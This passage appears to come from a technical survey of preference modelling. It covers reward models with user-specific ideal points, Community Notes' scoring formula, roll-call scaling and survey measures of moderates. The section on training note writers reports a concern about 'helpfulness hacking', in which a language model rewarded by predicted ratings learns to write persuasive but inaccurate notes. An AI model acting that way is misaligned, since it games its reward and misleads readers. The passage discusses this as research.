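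One warning sign is a curve in the plot of people's second scores against their first. Subtracting each person's average rating also helps, because it removes $a^2$, and the example then needs only one factor. This is exact only for squared distance. With a bell curve or yes-or-no answers, some of the extra structure may remain.

Comparing two responses cancels $a^2$ but leaves $-x^2$. A reward model that adds up a few linear scores, as RBD does, can represent $-x^2$ only if the embedding contains something like it, and then needs part of a direction for it. The number of fitted directions can therefore exceed the number of ways in which users disagree. To choose between distance and direction, a developer could add $-x^2$ as a separate term and estimate its weight $c$ from users' choices. A clearly positive $c$ is evidence of a best value, provided that users have compared responses on both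 sides of it. Otherwise, the apparent best value may just reflect diminishing returns, as in the word-length example.

### Shared quality

Users also agree about many things unrelated to the squared term. Nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, whatever length they like. Political scientists call this shared appeal valence. Donald Stokes introduced the idea in the 1960s, when he distinguished issues on which voters take different positions from those on which they all want the same thing, such as honest government. John Londregan later included valence in models of legislators' votes. Here valence is called shared quality, the part of an item's appeal that is the same for everyone.

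If $q(x)$ is a response's shared quality, user $i$'s utility is

$$u_i(x) = q(x) - \lVert x - a_i \rVert^2 = \left[q(x) - \lVert x \rVert^2\right] + 2a_i'x - \lVert a_i \rVert^2$$

We can estimate only the sum in brackets from comparisons, not its two parts. If $q(x)$ can take any value for each response, every distance model has an equivalent direction model with a different $q$. A good fit therefore can't show that users have ideal points unless $q$ is restricted.

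Even the direction in which users want responses to change becomes uncertain. The two users' choices fit a model in which they are at 0.2 and 0.9 and all responses have the same quality. They fit equally well if the users are at 1.2 and 1.9 and quality falls by 2 for each unit of detail. In the second model, both users want more detail than any response offers, but the more detailed responses are worse in some other way. If the second model is right, a developer should train the chatbot to write better detailed answers, but if the first is right, there is no reason to go beyond 0.9.

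Reward models calculate quality from the text, which limits the values it can take, but a large network may still be flexible enough to fit either explanation. RBD's population direction is a simple linear version of a shared quality term. PAL-A has no separate term for quality, though it could represent one by adding a coordinate on which all users have the same, distant ideal value. Evidence from outside the choice data, such as experts' judgments of accuracy, would help separate shared quality from individual preference.

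### Community Notes

The best-known system that separates shared quality from viewpoint is Community Notes, the fact-checking program of the social network X. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The program began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that predicts the rating of note $n$ by user $u$:

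$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Current versions count a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean $\mu$ measures how readily people call notes helpful in general, and the rater intercept $i_u$ measures how lenient this rater is. The positions $f_u$ and $f_n$ are single numbers on a line, which the program learns from the ratings without any information about politics. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note intercept $i_n$ is the appeal that remains after accounting for the other terms, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

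Suppose $\mu$ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and there are two camps, at −1 and 1. Nine raters from the left camp and one from the right rate two notes. Note A gets an average of 0.8 from each camp. Note B gets 1 from everyone on the left and 0 from the rater on the right.

| Note | Average rating | Intercept $i_n$ | Position $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

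B has the higher average only because more people from the left rated it. Its intercept would be 0.1 however many raters came from each side, as long as both sides took part. (The table ignores the program's penalties.) The intercept measures agreement across camps because adding it to $\mu$ gives the rating the model predicts from a rater halfway between them. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as helpful, and a note with an intercept of −0.08 or less counts as not helpful. A would just qualify as helpful. The full system adds other models and rules, including a limit on how far a note's position may be from zero.

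Wojcik and colleagues checked the scores with surveys of Twitter users. People of different political affiliations found the notes chosen by this method helpful more often than notes chosen by a supermajority of raters. The method also works outside fact-checking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used it to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could agree on.

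The formula can be read as either a direction model or a distance model. If ratings fell with the squared distance between rater and note, the rater intercept could absorb the rater's squared position and the note intercept could absorb the note's. Under the distance model, $i_n$ is the note's quality minus a penalty for being far from the center, so a one-sided note could have a low intercept even if its quality were high.

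### How the penalties divide the credit

The note intercept also depends on where zero is on the line. As in the roll-call model, we can shift every position by the same amount without changing any prediction, as long as we adjust the intercepts to compensate. In the example, we could put the left camp at 0 and the right camp at 2. Note B, the partisan note, would then have an intercept of 0.6 and rank higher than note A, which would still have 0.4.

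Regularization settles this by adding a penalty for large values to the squared prediction errors. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept plus 0.03 times the square of each position. This pulls the average rater toward zero, so if one camp is much larger, zero may lie closer to that camp than to the true middle.

The other effect is on how the model divides credit between a note's quality and its viewpoint. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) points out that the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on positions. The model can therefore explain a high rating more cheaply by shared viewpoint than by quality. Suppose that all raters of a note rate it 0.6 higher than they usually rate notes, and that their positions are already known. Minimizing the errors plus the penalties gives:

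| Who rated the note | Note intercept |
|---|---|
| Ten raters at 1 | 0.10 |
| Ten raters at 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Ten raters at 0 | 0.59 |
| Ten raters at 1 and ten at −1 | 0.60 |

The ten raters at 1 are equally enthusiastic in the first and last rows, but the model attributes most of that enthusiasm to the note's quality only when the other camp agrees. With equal penalties, the intercept in the first row would be 0.30. The unequal penalties are a cautious choice. When only one camp has rated a note, the data can't show whether the other camp would like it, and the model treats much of its appeal as partisan.

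*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that the penalty keeps raters with few ratings near zero, so the model treats them as neutral. This is a weakness, because ten partisan newcomers could then have the effect shown in the third row. X filters raters by their record, which should limit the problem.

Goyal and colleagues also question whether quality should count equally for every rater. They multiply $i_n$ by a number for each rater that measures how closely the rater's judgments follow the estimated quality of notes, after removing the effect of viewpoint. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. They measure accuracy using the ratings themselves, because there is no independent record of which notes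 are good. A rater with accurate but unusual judgments could therefore lose influence.

The number of dimensions may matter too. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved predictions of new ratings. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people on the first axis, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. The notes that divided people on the second axis had equally low intercepts in the one-axis and two-axis models, so this gap doesn't show that the missing axis caused the low intercepts, and some of these notes may have been less helpful. But the one-axis model does lose the information that people at one end of the second axis liked them. Goyal and colleagues are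 wary of adding axes, because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes and the extra parameters might mostly fit noise.

### Training note writers on ratings

If a model can predict a note's intercept before anyone rates it, a developer can use the prediction as a reward. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed this and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft. The system would calculate the note's intercept from these predicted ratings and train a language model to write notes with high intercepts. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones X shows.

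This reward differs from an average of predicted ratings, which a writer could raise by pleasing the larger camp. But it measures only what raters have in common, which may include weaknesses as well as good judgment. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that aren't accurate. They also expect notes to converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores. Like the score in a direction model, the intercept has no built-in best value. If neutral wording raised it in past notes, training may keep pushing notes toward more neutral wording, even after this makes them unclear.

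X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these, the Community Writer, which their team at SpaceXAI developed. It uses two versions of the language model Grok, one of which was further trained on Community Notes data. Another specially trained version of Grok predicts whether drafts will earn helpful status and rejects the weaker ones. After a note is published, a simpler model uses the votes of raters with negative, neutral and positive positions to judge whether it seems likely to fail, and can delete it after as few as three ratings.

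In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed to the public, while using only 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues say the training uses what people previously found helpful, but don't describe the reward in enough detail to tell how closely it follows the 2025 proposal. A related feature, Collaborative Notes, uses feedback without retraining the model. An AI system drafts a note, then revises it in response to ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

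An earlier field test gives a hint about which notes raters favor. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that 13% of their AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes. But only 1.1% of the AI notes were rated not helpful, versus 4.1% of human notes, and the average intercepts were similar. This pattern could arise because the AI notes were inoffensive or because they had too few ratings. The AI writer submitted its notes later and received fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

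Unlike a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons, Community Notes gets ratings from people on each new note. Raters can therefore reject a style that has gone too far, and their ratings can correct the next round of training. This protects against excesses that raters notice, such as vague or preachy notes, but much less against a false note that both camps find convincing.

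## What a user's position and an axis mean

A user whose fitted ideal point lies in the middle of a line may want something in the middle, may have strong preferences that point in opposite directions on different topics, or may be answering at random.

### Three users in the same place

Suppose short, medium and long responses lie at −1, 0 and 1. One user always wants medium-length answers. Another wants short answers about code and long ones about history, and so has an ideal point of −1 for code and 1 for history. A third clicks without reading. With the squared-distance formula and logistic noise, they choose as follows:

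| Choice | Always wants medium | Code and history user, on code | Same user, on history | Same user, both topics | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium over short | 73% | 27% | 95% | 61% | 50% |
| Medium over long | 73% | 95% | 27% | 61% | 50% |
| Long over short | 50% | 2% | 98% | 50% | 50% |

If every pair comes up equally often and half the questions are about code, a model with one ideal point per user places all three users at 0. None of them favors long responses over short ones overall, so no other position fits better. They differ in how often they choose the medium response, but a model that assumes the same noise for everyone can't represent that difference.

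The effect of random answers is easiest to see when all items have the same norm, meaning that they are equally far from the origin. PAL-B's responses are an example. The squared lengths of the items then cancel, and the log-odds that a user with ideal point $a$ chooses $x$ over $y$ are

$$2a'(x - y)$$

A user who answers at random chooses each item half the time, so the log-odds are zero for every pair. If the items differ in every direction, only $a = 0$ gives this result. If only some answers are random, the estimate moves part of the way toward zero. For example, with items at −1 and 1, a user at 0.5 chooses the item at 1 about 88% of the time. If half of this user's answers are random, the rate falls to 69%, and the model places the user at 0.2.

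This holds only on average. In ten random choices between the same two items, there is an 11% chance that one item wins at least eight times, which would put the user at least 0.35 from the origin. A penalty on large values would pull such estimates back toward the origin, but it would also pull back the estimate for a sincere user who had made only a few comparisons.

If a user chooses at random, PAL-B may not be able to place them at the origin. With prototypes at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the closest possible vector is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the responses vary equally in all directions, the model gives this user equal weights on the two prototypes, as if the user were half one type and half the other.

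### Moderate voters and mixed voters

Political scientists disagree about how many voters in the middle of their scales hold moderate views. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that these scales mostly measure how consistently a person takes one side. He asked Americans about 12 issues and offered seven concrete policies on each, numbered from left to right. Policies 3 and 5 were the typical Democratic and Republican positions, and 4 lay between them. Policies 1 and 2 were further left than almost any Democrat in Congress supported, and 6 and 7 were further right than most Republican politicians did.

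Most people's average answer was close to 4. But on a typical issue, only 18% chose policy 4, and about 45% chose one of the four extreme policies. People looked moderate because their extreme answers on different issues canceled out in the average.

Noise could produce the same pattern. If someone picks one of seven answers at random each time, 57% of their answers will be extreme and the average will be about 4. To check, Broockman put the same questions to 515 people twice. If their answers had reflected one underlying ideology plus a lot of noise, a person's first answer on an issue would have predicted their later answer on that issue hardly better than their later answers on other issues. The average correlation was 0.56 within an issue and 0.13 between issues. Many people therefore had lasting opinions that a single ideology could not explain.

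He also estimated ideal points from a separate set of yes-or-no questions, using the kind of model researchers use for roll calls. People with middling scores were no more likely to support moderate policies than people with extreme scores were. People who knew more about politics sided with one party more often, so their scores were more extreme, but they supported fewer policies more extreme than the parties' own.

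Matching someone's average position can therefore be a poor way to give them what they want. Broockman imagines a district with five voters and five issues. Every voter has a mix of liberal and conservative views, but a majority takes the liberal side on each issue. A representative who always votes with the majority looks more liberal than all five voters. To look more representative, they would have to vote against the majority on any couple of issues. Similarly, a chatbot that always gives medium-length answers to the user who asks about code and history matches the user's fitted position but gets the length wrong on both topics.

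### How many are really moderate?

*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 285,000 responses to a large US election survey from 2010 and 2012–2018 to estimate how common different kinds of voter are. Its model assumes three types of respondent, each with its own rule for answering yes-or-no questions about policy.

| Type | Chance of a yes | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | depends on the person's ideal point, as in a roll-call model | 72.8% |
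| Outside the dimension | differs between questions but is the same for everyone of this type | 20.7% |
| Inattentive | 50% on every question | 6.5% |

The program estimates the rules and the shares together. It then calculates how probable each person's answers are under each rule and combines this with the shares to get the probability that the person belongs to each type. For example, an inattentive person has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving any particular set of answers to 20 questions. If a person's answers are much more probable for someone at a certain point on the line, that person probably belongs to the one-dimensional type. The method needs at least 20 questions per person, so Fowler and colleagues could not apply it to Broockman's surveys.

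The 72.8% includes consistent liberals and conservatives as well as moderates. In most of the surveys, somewhat more than half of the people with scores near the middle were one-dimensional, and most of the others were outside the dimension. The overall share of one-dimensional people varied from 62.1% in 2015 to 81.5% in 2017. Opinions are unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so the questions probably affected the result.

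Fowler and colleagues checked whether the people they classified as moderate gave moderate answers. One survey asked about abolishing the minimum wage and about raising it to $15 an hour. One-dimensional people near the middle were the most likely to reject both proposals. They also took unpopular positions (those with less than 35% support) less often than liberals or conservatives did on questions the model had not used. Inattentive people took such positions most often. Broockman may therefore have found no link between middling scores and moderate views partly because his middle group included inattentive people.

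Broockman and Lauderdale's (2025) reply to *Moderates*, also titled *Moderates*, objects to how the model represents people outside the dimension. The model assumes they all have the same probability of saying yes to a given question. The group can therefore include people who are left-wing on economics and right-wing on social issues, or people with the opposite mix, but not both. One-dimensional people can be anywhere along a line, while everyone outside the dimension has to be near a single point. Most people with unusual views are closer to the line than to that point, so the model counts them as one-dimensional and often as moderate.

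They tested this on simulated voters, a third of whom had unrelated views in 15 policy areas. The model classified three-quarters of these voters as one-dimensional. It also labeled them moderate about twice as often as the other voters, although the share with moderate views on individual issues was the same in each group. In another test, they generated artificial answers with the same correlations between questions as the real surveys, but without separate types of people. The model still found about the same share of one-dimensional people as before.

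The 72.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many Americans have one-dimensional views. The minimum-wage answers are still evidence that some people in the middle hold moderate views, at least on that issue, but neither side has shown how many.

Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering several policies on each issue, as Broockman had done, and asking the same people again later. If $y_{ijt}$ is person $i$'s answer to question $j$ at time $t$, then

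$$y_{ijt} = \beta_j(x_i - \alpha_j) + \nu_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term is the answer that the person's ideology $x_i$ predicts. The second, $\nu_{ij}$, is a lasting personal opinion on that question, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is noise that changes from one survey to the next. A single survey can't separate the last two. In an earlier analysis of repeated answers, Lauderdale and other researchers found that ideology explained only about a quarter of the lasting differences in opinion.

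### A noise level for each user

Models of voting can also give each voter a separate noise level. Benjamin Lauderdale proposed this in *Unpredictable Voters in Ideal Point Estimation* (2010). In a reward model based on squared distance, it would mean adding a consistency parameter $k_i$ for each user:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_i\left(\lVert y - a_i \rVert^2 - \lVert x - a_i \rVert^2\right)}}$$

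A large $k_i$ means that the user nearly always chooses the closer response. At $k_i = 0$, every choice is a coin toss and the ideal point has no effect. For the three users in the first table, unlimited data would give these estimates:

| User | Ideal point | Consistency $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always wants medium | 0 | 1 |
| Code and history | 0 | 0.45 |
| Random | undetermined | 0 |

The new parameter separates the random user from the one who wants medium-length answers. The developer then knows that the random user's choices contain no information about a preferred length, and can use the population average instead. But the model misdescribes the user who asks about code and history as a rather careless user who likes medium-length answers, even though this user would pick the long response over the short one 98% of the time on history. A low $k$ shows only that a single ideal point doesn't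 predict someone's choices well, not why.

If all items have the same norm, the log-odds become $2k_ia_i'(x - y)$, so choices determine only the product $k_ia_i$. A careless user with an ideal point far from the origin then has the same choice probabilities as a consistent user with an ideal point closer to the origin in the same direction. PAL-B's requirement that user weights sum to one would help separate $k_i$ from $a_i$. With two prototypes that point in different directions, the direction of $k_ia_i$ determines the weights, and its length could then be used to find $k_i$.

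### An ideal point for each topic

The code and history user needs a different ideal point for each topic. *Multiple Ideal Points*, by Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland, develops a model of this kind for legislators. Researchers first sort the votes into policy areas, and the model then estimates which areas share an ideal point for each legislator. A legislator may have one ideal point for all areas, or one for agriculture and another for everything else.

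Fitting each area separately is simpler, but the results can't be compared because each area's scale has its own origin and unit. The joint model makes them comparable by requiring some legislators to have the same ideal point in every area. A one-dimensional scale requires at least two such legislators, and their identities are estimated rather than fixed in advance. The joint model also uses votes in one area to improve the estimates in others, which helps when an area has few votes.

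Moser and colleagues applied the model to 17 policy areas in the US House from 1981 to 2016. Even in the House of 2009–2010, where preferences were most consistent, 100 members probably had more than one ideal point. Ron Paul, for example, was very conservative on a single scale but less so on banking, civil rights, government operations and the economy, which roughly fits his libertarian views.

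An extra dimension applies to every legislator, including those who don't need it, whereas this model adds an ideal point only for the legislators and policy areas that need one. The two approaches can also give different impressions of the same Congress. Throughout Barack Obama's presidency, one dimension explained a high share of voting, but the proportion of members with a single ideal point changed a great deal.

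The model would estimate the code and history user's ideal points as −1 for code and 1 for history. This might not take many comparisons. If the user compares long and short responses five times on each topic, there is an 83% chance that all ten choices fit the pattern, compared with about 0.1% for a user who chooses at random. But a developer who tries hundreds of ways of dividing prompts into topics would probably find some that seem to fit a random user. Moser and colleagues choose the policy areas in advance, and their model adjusts for the many comparisons it makes between them.

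A reward model with fixed response positions already has a common scale across topics. If training also learns the positions, it could shift all history responses and all users' ideal points for history by the same amount without changing any predicted choice, because nobody compares a history answer with a code answer. To put both topics on one scale, the developer would then need some users who want the same thing on both, as in the model for legislators.

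### What PAL-B can represent

PAL-B's prototypes depend on the prompt, so the model can represent the code and history user without separate topic labels if one prototype matches this user's tastes. If many people share this combination of tastes, a few comparisons about code would then help predict a new user's choices about history.

But the user's weights stay the same for every prompt, so if one prototype always favors short responses and the other always favors long ones, no mixture of them favors short code answers and long history answers. Suppose we describe each prototype by two numbers, one for code and one for history, where −1 means a strong preference for short responses and 1 a strong preference for long ones. Three prototypes at $(-1, -1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$ are enough to produce all four combinations of short and long. But a user who strongly prefers short code answers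 and long history answers would get at best about $(-0.33, 0.33)$, so the model would understate at least one of these preferences. With ten topics, 11 prototypes are enough to get every combination of directions right, but representing every combination at full strength takes 1,024.

PAL-B also can't use information that isn't in the prompt. The same person may want a brief answer at work and a long one at home, and the wording of the question may not show which one they want.

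### What to call an axis

Researchers usually fit the axes first and then name them by looking at the items at each end. Rotating the space can change which items lie at the ends without changing any prediction, so the name depends partly on convention. Even when the axes are fixed, a single axis may combine several issues that tend to divide the same people. Moser and colleagues explain that the number of dimensions is just the number of hidden traits needed to predict votes accurately.

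An axis's name may also mislead readers about the cause of a pattern. In the House of 2009–2010, several conservative Republicans looked less conservative on votes about government operations. Moser and colleagues think these members were probably voting with the other extreme to protest against their own party's mainstream, not because they held moderate views on the subject. The researchers therefore describe their estimates as revealed preferences rather than ideology.

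Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn gave a similar warning about judges in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes* (2010). A score based on a judge's votes summarizes how that judge votes compared with others, but it doesn't show whether those votes came from political views or from a theory of how to read the law.

### Choosing the names first

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) names the dimensions first and then finds a direction to match each one. A language model is shown 100 pairs of options and asked why someone might choose each option. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for movies, and describes the low and high ends of each. It then judges which of two options has more of each quality. A Bradley-Terry model turns these judgments into scores, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores.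 A user's preferences are a list of weights, one for each named direction.

The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between movies. Each person made 20 choices. Some also saw what the model inferred after each choice, for example "You aren't into action intensity". One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could pick one of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love" in the movie version. The model used this feedback along with the choices. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices not used to fit the model.

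| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback by confirming or removing | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback by picking a level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The −0.7 is consistent with no effect, yet people in that group clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their feedback. The figures also come from settings the researchers tuned afterward. With the settings that produced the summaries people saw, neither kind of feedback measurably improved the movie predictions. People may like a description because they helped write it, even if it doesn't predict their choices better.

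Accurate prediction doesn't show that the names are right either. The researchers also tried the 10 directions along which the embeddings vary most, which have no names. These predicted movie choices about as well as the named directions but did slightly worse on moral dilemmas.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance, but did not test them with users. The dimensions overlapped considerably more than those for movies or moral dilemmas, and together they accounted for only 6% of the variation between the responses' embeddings. Dimensions whose names sound like separate preferences may therefore be hard to tell apart in the data.

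### Testing a label

To test a label such as "conciseness", a developer could ask people who haven't seen the model's scores which of two new responses is more concise, and check whether the axis ranks them the same way. Human judgments matter because a language model chose the names and supplied the scores used to derive the directions. Another language model might match the axis for the wrong reasons or, as the experiments with Reward Basis Decomposition showed, produce quite different directions for the same concepts.

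Even if the axis measures conciseness, users may be choosing for another reason. Short responses often contain fewer caveats, so a user who dislikes caveats would seem to like conciseness. The developer could offer this user a short response with several caveats and a longer one without any. Choosing the longer one would count against the label. Pairs of responses that differ only in length would test this more directly, although it is hard to shorten a text without changing anything else.

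To test whether a profile describes a user, researchers can show the user that profile and a stranger's, without saying which is which, and see whether the user recognizes their own. This is a better test than asking users whether a description fits them, because a vague description may seem to fit almost anyone.

The developer should also test the label on new topics. A user might prefer concise answers about code but not about history. If that user had compared only answers about code, the label "prefers concise answers" would describe every choice so far and predict the next ones about code, but it would fail on the first question about history.

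## How the choice of items and text features shapes the space

A fitted space can show only disagreements that the items reveal, and the mix of items affects which disagreement becomes the main axis. Suppose legislators' views on taxes and immigration are unrelated. A one-dimensional model will place the legislators by their views on taxes if 90 of 100 votes concern taxes, and by their views on immigration if 90 concern immigration.

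From 1950 to about 1980, NOMINATE's first dimension largely reflected party loyalty, and divisions over race appeared on the second (Bailey 2021, *Bridge Ideal Points*). Segregationist senators such as James Eastland and Richard Russell therefore look moderate on the first dimension. They are the most conservative senators on Bailey's own scale, which concentrates on votes and court cases about race, crime and culture.

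### The order of votes

The standard roll-call model treats the two outcomes of each vote as unknowns unrelated to any other vote. Clinton and Meirowitz (2001), in *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model*, object that the nay outcome is usually the policy already in place, which depends on earlier votes. In 1790, for example, Congress considered paying 3, 4 or 6% interest on debts from the Revolutionary War. Suppose the default is 6%, and members vote first on 3% and then on 4%. A yea on 4% is a vote to raise the rate if the 3% proposal passed and to lower it if that proposal failed, so a senator who wants low rates should vote nay in the first case and yea in the second. The standard model leaves out this dependence on earlier votes, and reordering the votes would not change its estimates.

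Ignoring the agenda can hide a dimension. Clinton and Meirowitz give an example with three legislators who vote on three proposals in turn:

| Proposal | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Policy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yea | yea | nay | A |
| B | yea | nay | nay | A |
| C | yea | yea | yea | C |

One dimension, with the legislators in the order 1, 2, 3, fits these votes perfectly if the outcomes can be anywhere, but not once the agenda is taken into account. Only legislator 3 preferred the old policy to A, so A must be left of legislator 3. Only legislator 1 preferred B to A, so A must be right of legislator 1. Moving the policy from A in either direction takes it further from one of these two, yet all three legislators preferred C to A. Fitting the votes therefore requires a second dimension, which allows C to be closer than A to all three.

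Clinton and Meirowitz proved that estimates that account for the agenda typically differ from those that ignore it, however much data there is. They fitted a one-dimensional model to the 108 proposals of the first US House (1789–1791) with and without the agenda. The two sets of ideal points had a correlation of 0.971, but the dividing points had a correlation of only 0.25. A researcher who only wants to know roughly where legislators stand may lose little by ignoring the agenda, but conclusions about the bills could change substantially.

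Knowing the agenda also makes it possible to estimate the outcomes themselves instead of only the midpoint between them. But the estimates were imprecise. For 26 of the 51 proposals that passed, the 95% interval covered the entire range of the legislators' estimated positions. The method assumes that each proposal competes with the last one that passed, and that nobody votes strategically. It suits the first House fairly well because members often considered similar proposals one after another, such as possible sites for the capital. But if members traded votes on the capital for votes on the debt, as some historians believe, the second assumption fails.

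### Votes that nobody records

Researchers can use a vote only if the legislature recorded how each member voted. *Roll-Call Vote Selection* (Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the rules of 145 legislative chambers and found that roll calls are typically discretionary. *Off the Record* (Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues, 2006) used a year of votes in the European Parliament to show how biased the resulting sample can be. An earlier working paper, *A Second Look at Legislative Behavior in the European Parliament* (Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues, 2004), found 4,668 votes in 1999–2000, of which 1,297 were roll calls.

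| Votes in the European Parliament | All votes | Roll calls |
|---|---|---|
| On resolutions | 2,263 | 1,124 |
| On legislation | 2,405 | 173 |
| From the constitutional affairs committee | 371 | 358 |
| From the environment committee | 767 | 6 |
| From the women's rights committee | 50 | 0 |

A space fitted to these roll calls can't contain a dimension that appears only in votes on women's rights, and environmental disputes would hardly affect the space.

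Party groups requested most of the roll calls. They may do so to check on their own members, to advertise a position or to embarrass a divided rival. If a group avoids roll calls when it expects its own members to split, parties will look more united than they are.

Hix, Noury and Roland (*Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?*, 2018) tested this last possibility. In 2009, the Parliament made roll calls compulsory for final votes on legislation, while other roll calls still depended on a request. If groups had been requesting roll calls on votes where they were united, unity on final votes should have fallen relative to unity on other roll calls. The study found no significant difference. This is reassuring about party unity, but it doesn't settle how many dimensions the Parliament has. Hix and colleagues agree that requested roll calls are not a random sample, and they can't tell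 how members behave when nobody records their votes. They report that Simon Hug used electronic records in Switzerland to compare public votes with the others, and found parties more united in the public ones.

### Instructions that hide disagreement

The instructions given to annotators can have a similar effect on reward data. Suppose a strict rubric requires them to choose the shorter of two correct answers. The users at 0.2 and 0.9 on the line from brief to detailed would then make the same choices, and a model would give them the same ideal point, which would reflect the rubric rather than their own preferences.

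Chen and colleagues suspect that rubrics had this effect in Pick-a-Pic. That is plausible, but confirming it would require showing the same pairs to some people with the rubric and to others without it.

### Responses that are too alike

Even annotators who are free to follow their own tastes can only choose among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the chatbot almost always writes secular answers, people's choices among them can't reveal this difference.

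The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how common the problem is. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, and each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four responses to each. One response was a chatbot's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, coded 0, 0.5 or 1.

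People's scores centered on the balanced position, but in every country many people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used another model to score the answers. In English, nearly all the scores were in the quadrant for secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

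Some of the variation between people must be chance. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension came from at most about seven choices, so someone with no preference could easily score 0.35 or 0.65. That makes the 41% a rough figure. The models' scores were averaged over all the prompts, and chance doesn't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and security values.

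Developers usually draw candidate responses independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four from the same model, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average. If that rate were the same for every prompt, about 4% of individual responses would be traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent draws for a 60% chance of getting one.

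The researchers reached the same 60% with four responses by prompting the model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It also raised the share of sets with a response that emphasized security from 30% to 53%.

The researchers next tested whether the extra variety makes preferences easier to learn. Using prompts from PRISM, they created three sets of candidate responses: independent draws from one model, the original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from one model. An AI judge labeled the candidates according to a chosen value, and the researchers trained chatbots on those labels. With independent draws, even from 21 models, the trained chatbots expressed the chosen value better than the original chatbot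 only about half the time, which is what we would expect if they had learned nothing. With negatively correlated responses, they did so about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows what a method can learn from each set of candidates, but because the same AI judge supplied the labels and graded the results, it doesn't show how well the method would satisfy real people.

The team used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, a separate group from the 15,000 survey participants. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

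Even with more varied responses, individual user weights didn't improve predictions on Community Alignment in the Reward Basis Decomposition experiments. The wording of the sampling prompt also affects which disagreements the responses reveal. Asking for diverse values should bring out disagreements about values, but it may do little to reveal who prefers short answers. If a value dimension dominates the fitted space, the developer's choice of prompt may be part of the reason.

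### Putting different groups on one scale

When two groups have chosen between different items, their scores are on different scales, as they are when policy areas are fitted separately. Shor, Berry and McCarty (2007), in *A Bridge to Somewhere*, point out that researchers therefore can't directly compare scores from one state legislature with scores from another or from Congress. To compare them, researchers need people or items that both groups share. Using these to link the scales is called bridging.

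Suppose two people belong to both groups, keep the same views, and are at −1 and 1 on the first scale and at 0 and 0.5 on the second. A position $x$ on the first scale corresponds to $0.25 + 0.25x$ on the second, so someone at 0.75 on the second scale would be at 2 on the first. Two shared votes can also link the scales, because each vote has a dividing point on both.

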